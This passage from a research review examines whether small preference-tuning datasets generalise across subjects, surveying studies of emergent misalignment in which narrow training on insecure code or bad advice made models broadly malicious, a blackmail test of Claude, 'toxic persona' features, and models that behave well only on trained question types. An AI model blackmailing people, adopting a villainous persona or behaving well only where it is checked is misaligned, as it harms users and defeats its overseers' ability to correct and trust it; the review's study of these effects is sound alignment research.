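The experiment does not isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the added instructions and the rewriting could also have changed an answer's tone, length and recommended action. A cleaner test would keep the action and length the same and vary only the explanation. In code review, the company's chosen answers could explain that a test result covers only what the test checked, a principle that also holds for drug trials. No one in these studies tried this with preference pairs.

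### Why Anthropic's documents worked better

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents and found a much larger effect than OpenAI did. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a smaller model, the advantage persisted through further reinforcement learning.

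The amount of text does not explain the difference, since one of Anthropic's collections had just over 300 million tokens and OpenAI's had 340 million. The content may matter more, because OpenAI's documents showed an AI choosing one action over another in a particular scenario, while Anthropic's described a whole character and the thinking behind its choices. Anthropic's later reinforcement learning also targeted harmlessness, which pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in maths and coding.

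The two studies' results may also differ less than they appear to. Blackmail was one of the two chat tests on which OpenAI's versions differed, and the model that had read about good AI did better on it than the one that had read about bad AI. If Anthropic had relied on other tests, or OpenAI on blackmail alone, their conclusions might have been closer.

### What this means for a few hundred pairs

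The OpenAI trait study makes it more plausible that good conduct can carry over from one subject to another. It doesn't show whether training on 600 DPO pairs would have this effect, because nearly everything about the study's training is different.

The first difference is scale. The trait conversations were a small share of a large training run, but there could still have been far more than a few hundred of them. *Open Character Training* (2025), which does use DPO, taught models a character from chosen and rejected answers, with about 6 million tokens for each model and character. If the company's 1,200 answers average 200 tokens, they total 240,000 tokens, or one twenty-fifth as much.

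The grading also differs. OpenAI's criteria were specific to each conversation, so they could reward a firm answer in one case and a cautious one in another. The company's pairs never penalise too much caution. They are also fixed in advance, whereas the reward in reinforcement learning can penalise new mistakes as the model starts to make them.

The starting model may matter as well. OpenAI and Anthropic were training their own models, which had already learned a lot about good conduct and may have needed only a little more training to apply it more widely. A smaller open model may have learned less. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, training on the same DPO pairs greatly improved summaries from one starting point and hardly improved them from another.

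In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) give evidence that the method matters. They trained three models towards each of 24 traits and measured the effect on the other 23. For supervised fine-tuning they used just 50 example answers per trait, which is closer to the company's scale. They also used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, with a judge's score for the trait as the reward. Across all their methods, including prompting, the other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the intended one.

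The training method affected which other traits changed. The side effects of fine-tuning correlated at 0.71 with those of the same fine-tuning on other models, but at only 0.42 with those of GRPO on the same model. The side effects of reinforcement learning are therefore a weak guide to those of another method, even when both aim at the same trait. Hunter and colleagues did not test DPO, and they ran each combination only once.

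They also fine-tuned models on conversations designed to teach no particular trait, and this too changed the models' conduct. One model became less caring towards the user. A few hundred pairs could therefore affect answers about medicine or privacy for reasons unrelated to what the pairs were meant to teach. The company's control copy, tuned on spelling and tone, would help detect such effects.

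## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

The largest side effects on record come from training a model on one kind of bad answer. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment.

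In the usual test, a model answers eight open-ended questions many times, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that the original study found misalignment in roughly 20% of GPT-4o's answers, about 50% of GPT-4.1's and 4.7% of those from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model.

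*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from the original study. Training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The second control suggests that the effect depended on what handing over flawed code without a warning implied about the assistant, and not on the code alone.

Training a model on bad advice can also make it broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model was asked for quick ways to make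 money and suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. The medical set had 7,049 examples and was paired with a matched set of good advice. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's 14-billion-parameter models reached 40% misaligned answers, while 99% of answers stayed coherent.

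Nearly all of these experiments used SFT on deliberately bad examples. They are evidence that narrow training can change behaviour on distant subjects, but the company with 600 technical pairs would be using preference tuning on good examples.

### The same kind of data with preference methods

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, o3-mini, on insecure code and three kinds of advice, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned, although the grader gave it only a score, not bad text to imitate. They take this as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

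Puri and Prakash (2026) test DPO most directly in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They wrote 1,000 preference pairs in either medicine or finance, each with one sound answer and one plausible but harmful answer of similar length and caution, and marked the harmful one as chosen. They trained language models on these pairs with DPO, or on the harmful answers alone with SFT, and also trained two existing reward models on the pairs. A different language model wrote the 799 test pairs, which covered the two training subjects and six others, such as law, careers and home safety. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each model favoured the harmful answer.

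| Model family and training subject | Language model before | After SFT | After DPO | Reward model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, finance | 24.8 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 95.5 |
| Llama, medicine | 24.8 | 54.2 | 66.8 | 87.6 |
| Qwen, finance | 22.5 | 47.4 | 30.9 | 95.7 |
| Qwen, medicine | 22.5 | 46.3 | 30.0 | 91.5 |

The Llama reward model had never favoured a harmful answer before this training. For the Llama language model, 1,000 DPO pairs from one subject reversed most of its rankings across eight subjects. Judged by rankings alone, DPO would seem more damaging to Llama than SFT. But when Puri and Prakash asked the eight open questions, none of the 800 answers after DPO was misaligned, compared with 1.2% to 8% after SFT.

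*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found DPO weaker than SFT at making a model unsafe, but good at restoring safety across varied prompts. It attributes this to DPO comparing whole answers rather than training the model to reproduce an unsafe answer word by word.

The spread weakened when the test looked less like the training data. All 799 test pairs were requests for advice, so they shared the training data's format and inverted standard but covered different subjects. On pairs built from the eight open questions, the Llama reward model favoured the harmful answer 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training. On a public safety benchmark, it lost 7 to 11 points of accuracy but still mostly preferred the safe answers. Almost every configuration was trained only once.

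One control matters more to the company than the harmful runs. Puri and Prakash trained the same reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as chosen. The rate at which the model preferred harmful answers rose from 0% to 9.5%, and the average lead of sound answers over harmful ones shrank from 37 points to 3. Puri and Prakash suggest that the politer answers were also vaguer and more reassuring, as the harmful ones tended to be. The angle between the model's representations of sound and harmful answers fell from about 28 degrees to 4. The harmful training also shrank this angle, and then reversed the order of sound and harmful answers.

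So a harmless preference in one subject can leave a reward model with much less margin in others. In the DPO-tuned language models, the two kinds of representation moved further apart instead.

### A character the model already knows

The leading explanation is that narrow training activates a character the model can already represent, rather than teaching it bad behaviour from the examples. Web text includes villains, con men and satirists, and a model that predicts such text well must represent how they talk. Such a character would provide insecure code or tell a heart patient to skip the doctor, so making it more active lowers the loss on training examples of this kind. The same character also affects answers to unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

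Wang and colleagues looked for such characters among the 2.1 million features that a sparse autoencoder found in GPT-4o's internal activity. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers and tested the effect of adding or subtracting each one. The feature with the strongest effect was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the trained models. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

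Some of the reasoning models wrote in their private reasoning that they were playing another role, such as a "bad boy" persona.

The term "persona" probably covers several characters. Training on obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Models trained on the obviously wrong advice gave correspondingly more absurd answers than those trained on the subtly wrong advice.

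Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. Steering a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and it returned misaligned models almost to normal. When they traced the features to a million web documents, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

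Drake and Eberstadt report a result that fits this account poorly. They pushed a model away from the persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, which should have prevented the spread, but misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50% in three separate runs. Removing the direction after training had roughly halved the misalignment. The persona thus affects how a trained model answers, but blocking it during training can push the model towards a different, worse solution.

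### Rival accounts

Soligo and colleagues argue that the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one, because a model that gives harmful advice only in medicine must also learn to recognise medicine. According to Puri and Prakash's summary of the work, training can find a narrow solution when a penalty discourages other changes. But for the same size of weight change, the general solution has a lower loss and is more robust to small disturbances. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that stayed more aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

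This account is compatible with the persona explanation, because a character the model has already learned may make the general solution easy to learn. The gradients from the narrow examples would then overlap strongly with a direction that all subjects share.

A second rival explanation is limited capacity. Many of these experiments use LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) proposes that a tightly constrained update cannot learn only the coding flaw, so it changes the model's whole personality instead. Across ranks from 2 to 512, misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50.

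Drake and Eberstadt found 3.4% misaligned answers after low-rank LoRA training on insecure code, but only 0.3% after training all the weights on the same data. Training all the weights on bad medical advice still caused substantial misalignment, so broad misalignment does not require low-capacity training. To explain both results, they propose that a large update can confine a behaviour to its training domain only if the behaviour is remote from the model's persona. On this account, an undisclosed coding flaw is remote enough, but openly dangerous medical advice is not.

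The third possibility is erosion, in which narrow training wears away earlier safety training and the model drifts back to what it was before. Drake and Eberstadt measured a large drift of this kind, but it also appeared after training that didn't cause misalignment, whereas movement towards the persona was specific to training that did. Wang and colleagues ran the same SFT experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so erosion can't be the main cause in that model.

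### Whether good conduct spreads as easily

The correct-advice controls do not show whether good examples spread. They left the misalignment score at zero, but the model already scored near zero before training. The test also counts only malicious, illegal or unethical answers, so it could not have detected a small improvement in honesty.

There are also reasons to expect narrow training on good answers to change behaviour less broadly than narrow training on bad ones. Insecure code is very unlikely under the character of a helpful assistant, so training on it has to change the character, whereas that character would have written a good answer anyway. Under SFT, an answer that the model already gives a high probability has a low loss and causes little change. Under DPO, every pair starts with the same weight, even if the model already gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the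 rejected one. The training would still change the model, but if its handling of evidence had little room to improve, the change might perhaps be towards longer-winded or more hesitant answers.

Narrow training on good examples does improve behaviour broadly when the model is already misaligned. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice, a subject far from code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

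This is impressive far transfer, but the model may only have been returning to the character it had before thousands of examples changed it. The repair was also incomplete, since the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training on health advice corrected the general trait in other domains, but the coding habit had to be corrected with training on code.

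OpenAI's trait experiments produced modest gains on most outside tests, which suggests that good conduct can also spread in a model that was never deliberately damaged. The company's case depends on how often its model already overclaims. If it often overclaims about both patches and drug trials, there is a shared tendency to correct.

### Adding a little good data to bad

A developer might try to keep a trained behaviour narrow by mixing in examples of ordinary good conduct. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this by trying to train Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while behaving well everywhere else. The harmful advice stood in for any behaviour that is useful in one setting and dangerous in others. They had about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers to mix in.

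Mixing these 300 examples into the training data slightly lowered general alignment instead of restoring it. The model fitted the examples but did not generalise from them to other questions. Giving them more weight in the loss improved general alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. Two other methods using the same examples gave a better trade-off. One penalised any change from the original model's probabilities for answers to those prompts, and the other applied DPO to pairs of aligned and misaligned answers.

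Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, also reports that adding a small DPO term to SFT on code hacking raised the average alignment score from 85 to 91. SFT on good answers alone did not work. However, the model was small, and another method scored 90.

Results from other mixtures are less consistent. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary chat, and only one of six models became clearly misaligned, at 18%. Wang and colleagues still found mild misalignment when three-quarters of the health advice was correct. Ordinary chat may protect better because it covers many subjects, whereas correct health advice has no examples of how to behave outside health, but the models and datasets differed too much to be sure. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiments, a more varied set of safety examples also protected the model better than the helpful-and-harmless one.

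Their second experiment used no harmful examples and is closer to the company's plan. They trained a small model on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model improved at maths but also began to confirm wrong answers, including ones to questions about capital cities and medicine that it could answer correctly when asked directly. The effect was weaker in those subjects than in maths.

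That dataset never included a case where the right response was to disagree, although nothing in it was false. The company's pairs have a similar gap, because the chosen answer never needs to be the bolder one. Adding corrections from another subject may not fix this. In this experiment, examples of the model correcting users about capital cities gave little protection on the maths problems, although the results varied a lot between runs.

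### Six hundred pairs from neutral conversations

A small, informal experiment used DPO at almost exactly the company's scale. The researchers took conversations on neutral tasks from PRISM, a collection in which people from many countries rate chatbot answers. They made about 600 preference pairs for each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico) from the ratings of people there, and tuned a separate copy of a tiny model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each set. They then tested whether each model answered opinion surveys more like people from the country whose ratings it was tuned on.

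Tuning a model on one country's preferences did not bring it closer to that country's opinion. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, all four models scored about 0.74 against American and British opinion and 0.70 to 0.72 against Chilean and Mexican opinion. The British-tuned model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean-tuned one. The American and British models matched their own countries about 0.02 better than the average of the other three countries, but every model matched those two countries best, so this is not evidence of transfer. The uncertainty ranges all included zero.

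The American and British models differed reliably in only three of the 22 style features measured: use of colons, use of question marks and variety of vocabulary. A classifier that used all 22 features to predict which model had written a text was right 52.7% of the time, with a spread of nearly ten points, which is no better than chance.

This result eases the worry that a few hundred pairs will pass on the politics of whoever marked them, but it is weak evidence about whether the company's intended trait will generalise. An American and a Chilean would often prefer the same answer to a neutral question, so the four datasets may have differed very little. The company's pairs all follow one rule, which is a far stronger signal, and a larger model may be better able to generalise from them.

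### Good behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere

If a model can play several characters, some of them might behave well in training and differently elsewhere. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues deliberately built small models like this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They used school science questions labelled A or B. They used SFT to teach a model to answer sometimes as "Alice", who answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and sometimes as "Bob", who does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only.

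The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The two sets of questions differed only in their labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer the B questions. In a larger version with six labels and twenty policies, training on three labels brought accuracy to about 60% on those three and to zero on the others.

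The mathematics is simple if the policies themselves stay fixed and training only changes how often the model uses each. Let policy $i$ have share $w_i$ and average training reward $r_i$, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward of the whole mixture. The shares come from adjustable scores $\eta_i$, with $w_i$ proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, and gradient training changes each score at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

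Policies with below-average reward lose share. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that when two policies tie for the highest reward, the one with the larger starting share pulls further ahead.

This second result is directly relevant to the company. Suppose its model starts as a mixture of three policies: careful about evidence in every subject (30%), careful only in technical subjects (20%), and careless everywhere (50%). On technical prompts, the first two earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0. Under the formula, by the time the careless policy has shrunk to 1%, the first has about 82% and the second about 17%. If the first two had started at 20% and 30% instead, their final shares would be swapped. The model would then usually be careless about medicine, even though its training data and technical scores would be the same.

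Real models are unlikely to be so tidy, and DPO does not follow this equation exactly. Barzdukas and colleagues put the policies into their models by hand, so their experiments show that such a failure is possible, not that it is common. Most of their tests used artificial labels, but one used two sets of exam questions instead, one on reading and one on science. Training on either set still drove accuracy on the other to zero. A model could tell a router log from a drug trial at least as easily as it could tell those two sets apart.

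## Whether more domains or more examples help more

A model that is careful only in technical subjects can fit technical preference pairs as well as one that is careful everywhere, so adding more technical pairs doesn't distinguish between the two. A few pairs about history or household repairs could. This is the simplest reason to expect breadth (the number of distinct domains in the training data) to matter more for transfer than volume (the number of examples).

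The effects of more domains and more examples are hard to separate, because adding a domain usually adds examples too. A study can isolate the effect of breadth by spreading a fixed number of examples over more domains, and the effect of volume by adding examples from the same domains. The best studies of this kind use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than preference pairs.

### Tasks and examples in instruction tuning

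Instruction tuning is SFT on many tasks, each described in words, to teach the model to follow descriptions of tasks it has never seen. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected more than 1,600 tasks for this purpose in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. The English split has 757 tasks for training and 119 tasks of other types for testing, according to *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023).

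Wang and colleagues found that scores on unseen tasks kept rising as they added training tasks, by roughly the same amount with each doubling. Adding examples of the same tasks stopped helping at about 64 per task. Adding tasks also increased the total number of examples, but that probably does not explain the gain, because extra examples of the old tasks helped so little.

In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization to Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) kept the number of training examples at one million and varied the number of instructions they were divided among. They trained small models to rewrite strings of letters, where each instruction named a sequence to find and another to replace it with. Models trained on fewer than 300 instructions never learned to apply new ones, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with few examples of each. Their follow-up,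 *Only-IF* (2024), found that variety within a few domains was not enough for robust generalisation in language models, and that variety across domains helped even when data was limited. The threshold of several hundred instructions applies to the string task, and nobody knows the equivalent for subjects such as code review and medicine.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) became the best-known case for small datasets. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no preference tuning, and people rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. That headline result does not separate variety from quality, but a smaller experiment in the same paper comes close. Three 7-billion-parameter models each trained on 2,000 examples, and ChatGPT graded their answers on a six-point scale:

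| Training examples | Prompts | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, filtered | Varied | Good | 3.83 |
| wikiHow | All "how to" questions | Good | 3.49 |
| Stack Exchange, unfiltered | Varied | Mixed | 3.33 |

With the number of examples fixed, varied prompts and good answers both helped. Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange set from 2,000 examples to 32,000 did not improve results further. The two websites compared also differ in style, so variety may not explain the whole difference in results.

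### Why a few varied examples can be enough

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and skills before fine-tuning, which mostly teaches it what kind of answer to give. A model needs far less data to learn which of its existing abilities to use than to learn those abilities in the first place.

Suppose 1,024 rules could each explain which answer was chosen in every pair so far, and each new pair contradicts half of the remaining rules. Ten new pairs would then leave one rule. Real training is much less tidy, but variety matters for the same reason: a pair is useful only if it contradicts some of the remaining rules. One pair in which the evidence is overwhelming and the firm answer is chosen would rule out "use cautious words", while collecting 6,000 technical pairs instead of 600 would not. Similarly, a pair in which the shorter answer is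 chosen would rule out "write more".

Aggarwal's 540 matched cases taught a small model to decline unknowable questions in new subjects by selecting a rule the model already had. A small dataset can't do this if the model has no good rule to select, for example if it has no idea how to weigh a trial without a comparison group.

### Prompts, answers and marks can each vary

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) divides preference data into three parts, which helps to make "diverse data" more precise. A prompt $x$ comes from a distribution of prompts $\mu$, two answers come from a model $\pi$, and a preference distribution $p^*$ determines which answer wins. The probability of drawing a particular prompt and two answers, with the first one preferred, is

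$$\mu(x)\,\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)\,p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

Both new subjects and new prompts within an old subject change $\mu$. More varied answers change $\pi$, and a new standard for a good answer changes $p^*$. A developer can multiply the number of pairs without changing any of these much.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a model with DPO after SFT to write sonnets, and scored its text by how closely it overlapped with the real poem. This small experiment shows how little the further DPO training may achieve.

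| Preference pairs | Distinct prompts | Change from SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 97, from the sonnets used in SFT | Not new | +0.19 |
| 65, from unseen sonnets | 65 | +0.28 |
| 325, with several rejected continuations per prompt | 65 | 0 |

Using five times as many pairs on the same number of prompts produced no gain, which the study attributes to the model seeing the same prompts repeatedly. All the differences are tiny relative to a score of about 42, so the ranking may be noise. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating more pairs as more data when the number of prompts has not changed.

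*DCRM* (2025) instead varies the answers, picking training pairs from a pool of responses to each prompt. With five responses in the pool, a Llama model's score on one benchmark rose from 12.57 before tuning to 22.41, and with eight it reached 23.35. The paper's tentative explanation for the shrinking gains is that all the responses came from a single model, which limits how different they can be. If so, the company might gain more by having several models or people write the answers, though this would vary the wording and reasoning without adding new subjects.

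### Five preference datasets under one recipe

The largest comparison of preference data varies subjects, size and quality together. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO with five public datasets on eight models, keeping the training settings the same for each model. The datasets differed in size, and most models went through their data once, so a larger dataset also meant more updates.

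Four of the datasets are general mixtures, and the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only programming. The ORPO dataset shares its name with a training method, but every model here was trained with DPO. The table shows the published results averaged separately for two coding benchmarks and twelve others, which cover knowledge, reasoning, common sense, maths and following instructions. Each cell gives the change in points from the SFT model, first for Llama-3.1-8B and then for Qwen-2.5-7B.

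| Dataset | Approximate size | Coding | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | +6.2, +6.9 | +3.5, +2.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | +1.4, +2.8 | +1.3, +1.7 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | +10.0, +10.8 | −1.6, 0.0 |
| ORPO | 44,000 | +2.5, +4.6 | +1.9, +1.5 |
| HelpSteer | 11,000 | +0.4, +1.9 | +0.3, +0.2 |

The Code-Preference-Pairs row is the closest match here to the company's plan. Training on more than 55,000 pairs from one technical subject raised coding scores by about 10 points but produced no useful average gain elsewhere. Results for the other six models were similar, with average changes outside coding between −2.6 and +0.4 points. On MMLU, an exam whose many subjects include law and medicine, Llama lost 2.3 points and Qwen gained 0.4.

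One exception to this pattern is Llama's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Training on code pairs raised it from 46.8 to 56.2, almost as much as TuluDPO did. In these pairs, the rejected program often contains a planted bug, while the chosen one is correct and includes an explanation. The same training cut Llama's score on school science questions by 9.9 points and raised Qwen's TruthfulQA score by less than half a point, which suggests that the pairs did not teach the models to avoid errors in general.

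ORPO and UltraFeedback are close to Code-Preference-Pairs in size, so comparing them with it roughly tests whether covering more domains helps when the number of examples is similar. Models tuned on either of the two broader datasets did better outside coding than models tuned on Code-Preference-Pairs. Because both broader datasets contain maths, reasoning and factual questions like those in the benchmarks, these results show that covering a subject helps with that subject, but they don't establish transfer to unseen subjects.

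HelpSteer improved the models least, even though it has a fairly even spread of tasks outside factual questions. It is also the smallest dataset, and many of its pairs contain two answers of nearly equal quality, so the comparison does not show which of these weaknesses limited the improvement.

Djuhera and colleagues suggest that maths scores depend more on the number of maths pairs than on their share of the data. Their evidence is that TuluDPO has a smaller share than ORPO but does better, which is true only on the harder of the two maths benchmarks. On the easier one, GSM8K, ORPO did better with both models, although it has about 13,000 maths pairs and TuluDPO has about 46,000.

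### Fewer pairs with better marks

The same study includes a cleaner test of quality, in which Djuhera and colleagues scored every answer with a separate reward model. Its scores matched the preference labels on only 70–80% of the pairs in the four general datasets. Removing the mismatched pairs raised the average over all benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.5 points for all five datasets, on both Llama and Qwen. Training on fewer pairs from the same sources therefore worked better. Most of these benchmarks have fixed right answers, so the improvement doesn't come only from training the model to score well with the judge that later evaluates it.

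Selecting pairs whose answers were in the right order worked better than selecting pairs with a wide gap between the two answers' scores. In a test on a newer version of HelpSteer, keeping only pairs with wide gaps lowered the average by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen, while keeping all pairs in the right order raised it by 0.7 and 0.4. But the wide-gap filter discarded 60% of the pairs, so having less data may explain part of the drop.

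The researchers then built UltraMix, a mixture filtered for clear prompts, correctly ordered pairs and high-scoring answers. It has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and it beat TuluDPO on all eight models, by 2.1 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen. This is weak evidence that more domains help, because 81% of UltraMix's pairs come from TuluDPO and most of the gain came from selecting pairs.

In one step of building UltraMix, a change in subject mix does seem to have helped. Adding 3,000 factual and reasoning pairs to a version with 187,000 raised the average score by 0.7 points on Llama and 0.4 on Qwen, with gains in maths and coding too. Djuhera and colleagues take this as evidence that instruction-following examples help across tasks. The gain would be surprisingly large for 1.6% more data, but the scores have no error bars, and the combined share of factual and reasoning pairs rose only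 from 38.9% to 40.1%.

The filters' effects are also less predictable than the final result suggests. Removing wrongly ordered pairs raised TuluDPO's average on Llama from 54.0 to 54.9. Applying only that filter to all five datasets pooled together gave an average of 51.7, lower than with unfiltered TuluDPO. Removing wrongly ordered pairs is evidently not enough to fix a poor mixture, and the paper doesn't identify what was wrong with this one.

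### Reinforcement learning on maths and code

The same question about breadth applies to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, because most of the available problems are in maths and programming. *Breaking Barriers*, the 2025 study that measured accuracy inside and outside the training domain, found that gains transferred inconsistently. They were more likely to transfer between maths and code, where solutions have a similar structure, than to fields such as law and medicine, where they could disappear.

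*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared training on single domains with training on a mixture of six. Performance on maths, code and science improved easily with training on other domains, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables needed training of their own. The researchers attribute the difference to models having already seen a great deal of maths, code and science, which lets reinforcement learning bring out existing abilities. Because the mixture combined the single-domain sets, it had more examples as well as more domains.

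Medicine is also well covered in ordinary training text, so by this explanation, transfer to medicine should have been better than *Breaking Barriers* found. Familiarity with a subject may be necessary but not sufficient for transfer. Also, all these rewards are for correct answers, and a model can become much better at maths without becoming more honest about a weak drug trial.

### A case where more domains did not help

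In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a small network to predict whether an AI agent would complete a task, based on the agent's actions and what happened after each one. The network is not a preference-tuned language model, but they varied two kinds of breadth separately and found that only one helped.

The data came from three benchmarks (customer service, calling software functions, and clinical interviews that end in a diagnosis) and three models acting as the agent. For each new task, the predictor received a few labelled successes and failures, usually four of each, and judged other attempts by which group they resembled more. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so random guessing would score 0.5.

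A predictor trained on one model's attempts scored 0.795 on average on other models' attempts. Training on two models raised this to 0.835, close to the 0.86 for models it had trained on. Gill and colleagues credit model diversity alone, arguing that all the models attempted the same tasks. This is doubtful because they kept only tasks on which a model had enough successes and failures, which left 66 customer-service tasks for one model and 82 for another. Adding a model could therefore add tasks as well as attempts, although the number of training rounds stayed fixed.

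Adding benchmarks was a different matter:

| Tested on | Trained on one other benchmark | Trained on both others | Untrained network | Trained on the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.763 and 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.829 | 0.923 |
| Function calling | 0.745 and 0.777 | 0.763 | 0.807 | 0.879 |
| Clinical interviews | 0.617 and 0.619 | 0.623 | 0.678 | 0.793 |

On an unseen benchmark, every trained predictor did worse than the same network with random weights. Training on other domains had apparently damaged useful information already in the text representations. Adding a second training domain barely changed this result for clinical interviews, the case most like a move from technical work to medicine.

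A new model changes only the approach to familiar tasks, not the definition of success, whereas a new benchmark changes the tasks, the tools and the signs of success together. Two benchmarks may also be far too few to reveal what successful work has in common, and the experiment cannot show what effect twenty would have. Clinical interviews were also hard to predict because an agent can often reach the right diagnosis from its own medical knowledge without using the interview.

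A language model starts preference tuning having already learned far more than this small network, including something about what overclaiming looks like in many subjects. The result is therefore weak evidence that broad preference tuning would fail. It does give good reason not to assume that adding a domain will always help or at least do no harm.

### The case for broadening alignment data

The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for breadth with an analogy from computer vision. A network learning to recognise forks might be trained on forks with three and five tines. A fork with four tines would be new, but training examples surround it. One with six tines lies just outside the range on one dimension. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is new in several ways at once. The essay counts all three as "outside the training data", but argues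 that how far outside they are, and in which direction, matters a great deal.

For the company, database administration resembles the four-tined fork. The medical test is closer to the wooden one.

The essay is about decisions with much higher stakes, such as whether a model copies itself out of its developer's control or takes power that people have not given it. Developers train models on chat and small tasks, and hope that the resulting good conduct extends to these decisions. The essay recommends putting such decisions directly into the training data, adding more types of decision and varying irrelevant details, such as a scenario's setting and length, so that the model's judgement does not depend on them. Even a small proportion of such examples might help, so developers might not need many.

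The essay also raises several objections to its own proposal:

- Training a model to state a goal that conflicts with the rest of its training could amount to lying to it. A system that reasons well might notice the conflict and drop the goal.
- Developers must decide the right answer in each borderline case, and a badly chosen answer would spread too.
- Better behaviour in tests could give false confidence, and broader data does not directly address a model that has formed a goal of its own during training.
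- Little research has tested the idea on alignment itself, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

The objection about borderline cases is the most serious one for preference tuning. Im and Li's analysis suggests that each added value needs hundreds of its own examples, so a model trained on a broad dataset with conflicting standards could learn all of them badly. Variety within a subject also matters. OpenAI's health-only training improved conduct in other subjects, but its conversations covered many traits and difficult situations. A developer may get more from varied dilemmas in one subject than from repeating the same dilemma across many subjects.

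### 600 or 6,000 pairs, three subjects or twelve

The company has 600 technical pairs in three subjects. It could collect 6,000 pairs in the same subjects, or spread 600 pairs over twelve subjects, with 50 in each.

For database administration, which is close to the technical training data, 6,000 technical pairs are probably the better choice because they would cover more kinds of logs, faults and missing tests. The gain depends on new prompts, since ten rejected answers to each of 600 old prompts would add much less. Even new prompts may help little if the model has already learned the rule. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, got almost the same news summaries with a tenth of their data.

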